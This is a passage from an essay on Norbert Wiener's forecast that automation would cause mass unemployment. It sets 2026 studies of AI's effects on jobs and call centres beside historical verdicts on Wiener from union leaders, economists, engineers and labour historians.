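It is less clear that AI caused the whole gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap for young workers was 18 percentage points, but it halved once they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey, against 13 in the ADP payroll records. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment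 in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the gap in the payroll records kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so a temporary slump in hiring doesn't explain it very well either.

Research on unemployment also points to slow hiring. According to Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022 because people there take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. But Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculated that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023, and called AI exposure an important but not dominant cause.

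Several studies find little or no effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, thought that the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects on new graduates to show. They found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result did not change when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* compared several measures of exposure to AI. Most showed no detectable extra rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and two showed an extra rise of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab still saw no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes'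 *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results can be reconciled because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, and slow hiring can hold employment down without a wave of layoffs. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the shortfall.

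Call centres are a good place to look for whole jobs that AI can do, because much of the work is conversation. The forum post *Where will call center workers go?* puts the cost of a human agent at $2 to $10 a call, against pennies for AI. It assumes that the number of calls is fixed, which would make demand almost completely inelastic. But it mentions companies that dismissed their agents and soon rehired them, which it attributes to the technology not being good enough yet.

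Call centre employment has begun to fall, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such declines since at least 2009. In the Philippines, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment could grow there while falling worldwide if AI reduces the total amount of work but makes it easier to send abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language.

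Most call-centre workers who change jobs do not move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of them went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

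## How economists, historians and others have judged him

Commentators have called Wiener's forecast alarmist, naive, premature and farsighted, partly because they were judging different claims. Those who compare it with the unemployment rate usually find it wrong. His admirers tend to credit him with other insights, such as seeing that the owners of the machines might keep most of the gains.

### Managers and unions in his own time

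Time magazine reported that at the managers' dinner of 1950, the vice-president of Remington Rand denied that his company had built a Frankenstein's monster that could wreck society. He argued that history showed "an ultimate good in every new tool" and predicted that acceptance would be gradual. He was right about the pace, but gradual change can still cause unemployment if displaced workers can't find other work, and he did not say how many clerks a UNIVAC would replace.

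Reuther answered Wiener's letter within four days. In a telegram reprinted in the historian David Noble's *Progress without People* (1995), he said he was "deeply interested" and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. But according to a paper that Jonah Sinick quotes in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener could not convince union officials that the problem was serious, and his approaches never led to coordinated planning.

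Reuther came to see automation as "more blessing than curse", in the words of the historian David Steigerwald, quoted in The American Interest. He and other union leaders expected machines to take over the dirtiest and dullest jobs, while workers moved up to supervising the machines or doing office work. Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace people, and Ford granted a limited version in 1955. He was less keen on the campaign by the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, because he doubted that Americans would use the leisure "intelligently".

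The make-up of Reuther's union may also have mattered. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, compared two American cases between 1950 and 1975 and found that industrial unions, which represent many occupations, cautiously embraced automation, while craft unions opposed it more militantly. An industrial union like Reuther's could presumably hope to gain members in one occupation as it lost them in another, whereas a craft union might disappear along with its trade.

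Others in the labour movement were more hostile to automation. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, told its convention that automation was "rapidly becoming a curse to our society", according to Time's *Labor*. A left-wing account in the Marxists Internet Archive criticises Reuther for refusing to support workers who struck against automation in 1954, and for telling them not to fight progress.

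Reuther grew more worried as factory jobs disappeared. The Harvard Crimson's *Labor Convention* (1963) reported that he called the campaign for a shorter work week "a negative defense mechanism" that unions needed when society was not dealing with unemployment. He also called for federal job training and aid to distressed communities. This brought him closer to Wiener's view of the danger, but his union took neither of the two options Wiener had offered, which were to go into the business of making automatic machines or to try to suppress them. The first option still has supporters. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018) took up Wiener's advice to "steal a march" on employers and proposed that unions try to steer automation.

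### The economic objection

Sinick, who studied Wiener for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, concluded that his predictions looked naive, at least in hindsight. He thought Wiener had relied on a single argument that seemed strong, which was that if machines can do the work of low-skilled people, employers will dismiss those people and they will have no jobs. In Sinick's view, Wiener should have studied how earlier inventions had affected employment and asked why others did not share his fears, which might have led him to the economics of how new jobs appear. Sinick cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the more successful political forecasters draw on several disciplines and rely more on observation than on theory.

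Economists had not always been so reassuring. David Ricardo, a founder of the subject, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but he had changed his mind by 1821. As Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) recount in *Power and Progress*, he wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. Wiener reasoned in much the same way, but he lacked good evidence that machines would soon be able to do most of the work.

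One of Sinick's readers argued in Wiener's defense that Wiener had meant machines that could do any job an average person could do. If such machines cost less than a subsistence wage, they would, in the reader's view, obviously cause a great deal of unemployment, whatever new jobs appeared. Nobody had built them yet, so events had not refuted Wiener. Sinick replied that Wiener seemed to have had a short time scale in mind, and the reader answered that he had not found one in Wiener's writings.

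But Wiener gave a time scale of ten to twenty years in both the 1949 letter and the 1950 book. The reader's defence therefore works only for the undated claim of 1948, that the average person would eventually have nothing to sell. It does not cover the forecast of unemployment worse than the Depression, which Wiener expected to come from the much simpler equipment of his automatic factory. Sinick also pointed out that Wiener expected highly intelligent people to keep their jobs, which suggests that his early writings were not about machines with general human intelligence.

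Ronald Bailey objected more simply in Reason's *Were the Luddites Right?* that the mass unemployment "did not occur". He pointed out that employment in the United States had grown to a peak of 146 million in 2007. He stressed that new industries and new spending had created jobs. For example, the country had one restaurant for every 430 people in 1972 and one for every 320 about forty years later.

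This answers the unemployment forecast well but the slave-labour argument less well, because that argument was about the terms on which people would have to work. Bailey himself reported figures that support Wiener on this point. Between 1973 and 2011, inflation-adjusted hourly wages fell by nearly 30% for men without a high-school diploma and rose by 12% for college graduates.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, treated Wiener's warning as one in a long series of false alarms. Its paper *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* gives examples from President Coolidge's labour secretary in 1927 to the economist Wassily Leontief in 1983. ITIF traced such fears to the mistaken belief that an economy can produce more than people will ever want to buy, which the economist George Terborgh had criticised in *The Automation Hysteria*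 (1966). Wiener did argue something similar in 1964, when he said that an automatic factory could produce more than its whole market could absorb. But the 1950 passage that ITIF quotes is about workers competing with machines, and that argument doesn't depend on people running out of things they want.

A long record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one, but it can't show what would happen if machines became able to do most people's work, because no earlier machines could. ITIF also wrote that labour markets had always adapted, but adaptation can be very slow. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who wrote that after the early Industrial Revolution began, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, by many estimates.

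### The engineering objection

Mark Liberman mainly faults Wiener's engineering judgement. In *AI panics* he called the 1950 book the earliest explicit and credible warning about AI that he knew of, but said he had quoted it because it so badly underestimated the time scale. He thought Wiener had underestimated the difficulty of pattern recognition, robot control, speech recognition and text analysis.

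Liberman and Steve Levinson repeated Wiener's concerns in a 1981 *Scientific American* article on speech recognition, and in 2011 Liberman was still advising readers to wait and see. In 2016 he thought forecasters were making a similar mistake about human-like conversation. That warning looks less sound now, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only six years later.

### Verdicts on automation fears in general

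Some of the best-known judgements from the period were about automation fears in general rather than Wiener in particular. John Diebold, a consultant whose 1952 book *Automation* gave the word its modern meaning, did not deny that automation would increase unemployment, but he doubted that computers would quickly sweep through the whole economy. He thought that to automate a factory, a company had to redesign its processes, its machines and sometimes its products, not just add new controls. He regularly complained that critics were arguing from anecdotes. His own forecasts were uneven, and he wrongly expected videophones to be commonplace by 1969.

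In 1956 the sociologist Daniel Bell dismissed the prediction that unattended factories would turn out goods that a jobless population could not buy. "Such projections are silly," he wrote, as Akst recalls in *Automation Anxiety*. Bell did expect many older workers to have trouble finding suitable jobs again, and small areas to become depressed as their industries faded or moved away. He was right, except that the depressed areas were larger than he expected and came to include much of the industrial Midwest.

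The economist Herbert Simon was at least as optimistic as Wiener about what machines could do. He predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man could do. Yet he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the atomic bomb. When the economist Robert Heilbroner objected that there must be a limit to what people would buy, Simon answered that they would think of reasonable ways to spend the money. Simon made the same engineering mistake as Wiener but did not draw the same conclusion about jobs. He was too hopeful about incomes, however. His forecast for the average family after 2000 came to more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, the year Akst was writing.

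### Pay, power and the owners of the machines

Acemoglu and Johnson open *Power and Progress* with Wiener's 1949 warning of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". They chose a conditional statement about how factories value people rather than his forecast of unemployment. The statement suits their argument that new technology does not automatically benefit workers. They write that the textile factories of the early Industrial Revolution did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years. The gains spread after unions, elections and labour laws had changed how employers set wages and which machines they developed.

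In the United States, this supports Wiener mainly for the period after 1980, when the real incomes of many people without a college education fell. Acemoglu and Johnson describe growth in the decades after the Second World War, when Wiener expected the disaster, as rapid and widely shared. In *Book review*, the economics blogger Noah Smith was not persuaded by their case for steering innovation away from automation. He objects to their remedy, and Wiener could have been right about the problem even if that remedy is bad.

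Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who wrote a biography of Wiener, went further in a 2014 lecture that Technology and Society published in shortened form. They acknowledged that many people still thought the 1950 forecast overblown, but said the trend was "turning in his direction". They cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had reported that technology was destroying jobs faster than it created them. But American unemployment had fallen to 3.6% by 2019, and employment is now about 17 million above the 2007 peak that Bailey cited. Conway and Siegelman seem to have mistaken the slow recovery from the financial crisis for a lasting change, much as Wiener had done in the early 1960s.

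Noble made a similar mistake with Canadian figures. He wrote in 1994 that the catastrophe of the second industrial revolution "already rivals that of the first". Canada's average unemployment rate had risen every decade, from 2.7% in the 1940s to 9.3% in the 1980s and about 11% in the early 1990s. He insisted that recessions had little to do with it. But the rate then fell to about 7% by 2000 and below 6% in 2019, while computers kept spreading.

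Noble's other complaints have held up better. He argued that companies used information technology to weaken workers' bargaining power, speed up their work and move production to wherever labour was cheap. He wanted workers to resist new machinery, which is closer to Wiener's second option than to anything Reuther did.

A more moderate verdict in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) fits the American record better. Smart machines had eliminated some jobs, and service jobs had largely replaced those lost in manufacturing, usually at lower wages. Factories had also moved to Mexico and South-East Asia for cheaper labour, with or without smart machines.

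Some praise of Wiener's foresight has little to do with his forecast about unemployment. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Bynum credits him with "impressive foresight" for realising that cybernetics and computers together would have enormous social and ethical implications. Wiener was right about that, but he could still have been wrong about unemployment.

### Harder work instead of less

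The labour historian Jason Resnikoff questions the assumption, shared by Wiener and most of his critics, that automation meant machines doing people's work. In his 2019 dissertation, *The Misanthropic Sublime*, he argues that "automation" was more a way of talking about work than a particular technology, and that it treated the end of human labour as inevitable. Meanwhile, managers sped up the work, broke unions and moved jobs to places where labour was cheaper. He later developed the argument in a book, *Labor's End*.

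Jason Resnikoff's best example is the office computer. Manufacturers sold it by promising it would reduce human labour, but companies that installed it needed more clerical workers, he said in University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*. If he is right, Wiener was worried about the wrong thing. Workers had more reason to fear that employers would use the new machines to make them work harder than to fear losing their jobs.

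Chris Tilly, who studies technology in retail work, reviewed Resnikoff's book in *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, published in Catalyst. He agreed that companies had used new machinery as an excuse to rewrite jobs and speed up work, but thought Resnikoff had badly underestimated the gains in productivity. By Tilly's calculation, value added per manufacturing worker, after inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1974 and again between 1974 and 1997. Changes in what factories made explain part of the increase, and speed-up may explain more, but he attributed most of it to better technology. Workforces could grow, as Resnikoff found, even when machines saved labour, because lower prices can increase sales enough to create jobs and new systems often break down at first.

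Tilly's figures make it hard to believe that automation was mainly talk, but Resnikoff identifies a real gap in Wiener's forecast. Wiener said a great deal about the people machines would replace and much less about those who would keep working beside them.

### The forecast as a warning

Wiener's defenders can also say that he was warning that disaster would follow if industry treated the machines purely as a source of profit. But companies went on buying machines to cut costs, and their owners kept the profits. Some managers may have become more aware of the social dangers, as Wiener thought by 1954, but who owned the machines and why firms bought them did not change. His main condition was therefore largely met, and the disaster did not follow.

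Government did more than Wiener had expected. It supported demand, and President Johnson's Great Society programmes included some of the training and regional aid that Reuther wanted. But much of the protection was already in place when Wiener wrote. Unemployment insurance dated from 1935, and Congress had made it federal policy to promote high employment in the Employment Act of 1946. Wiener predicted disaster for a society that already had these policies, so he can't be excused on the ground that it changed course after his warning. This defence is even weaker for his letter to Reuther, in which he wrote that a critical situation was bound to arise "under any condition", although he may only have meant in peace as well as in war.

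There is little evidence that his warnings changed policy. If they did, it was most likely through Reuther, who had read the letter and later sat on the national commission of 1966. But Reuther could see for himself what was happening to jobs in the car plants, and the commission rejected the idea that automation was the main cause of high unemployment. The American Interest adds that the public debate ended almost at once when unemployment fell in the mid-1960s. Few people were still discussing automation when it began to eliminate large numbers of factory jobs after the recession of 1973–74.

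Nor could any policy have averted a disaster that the machines of 1970 were not yet able to cause.
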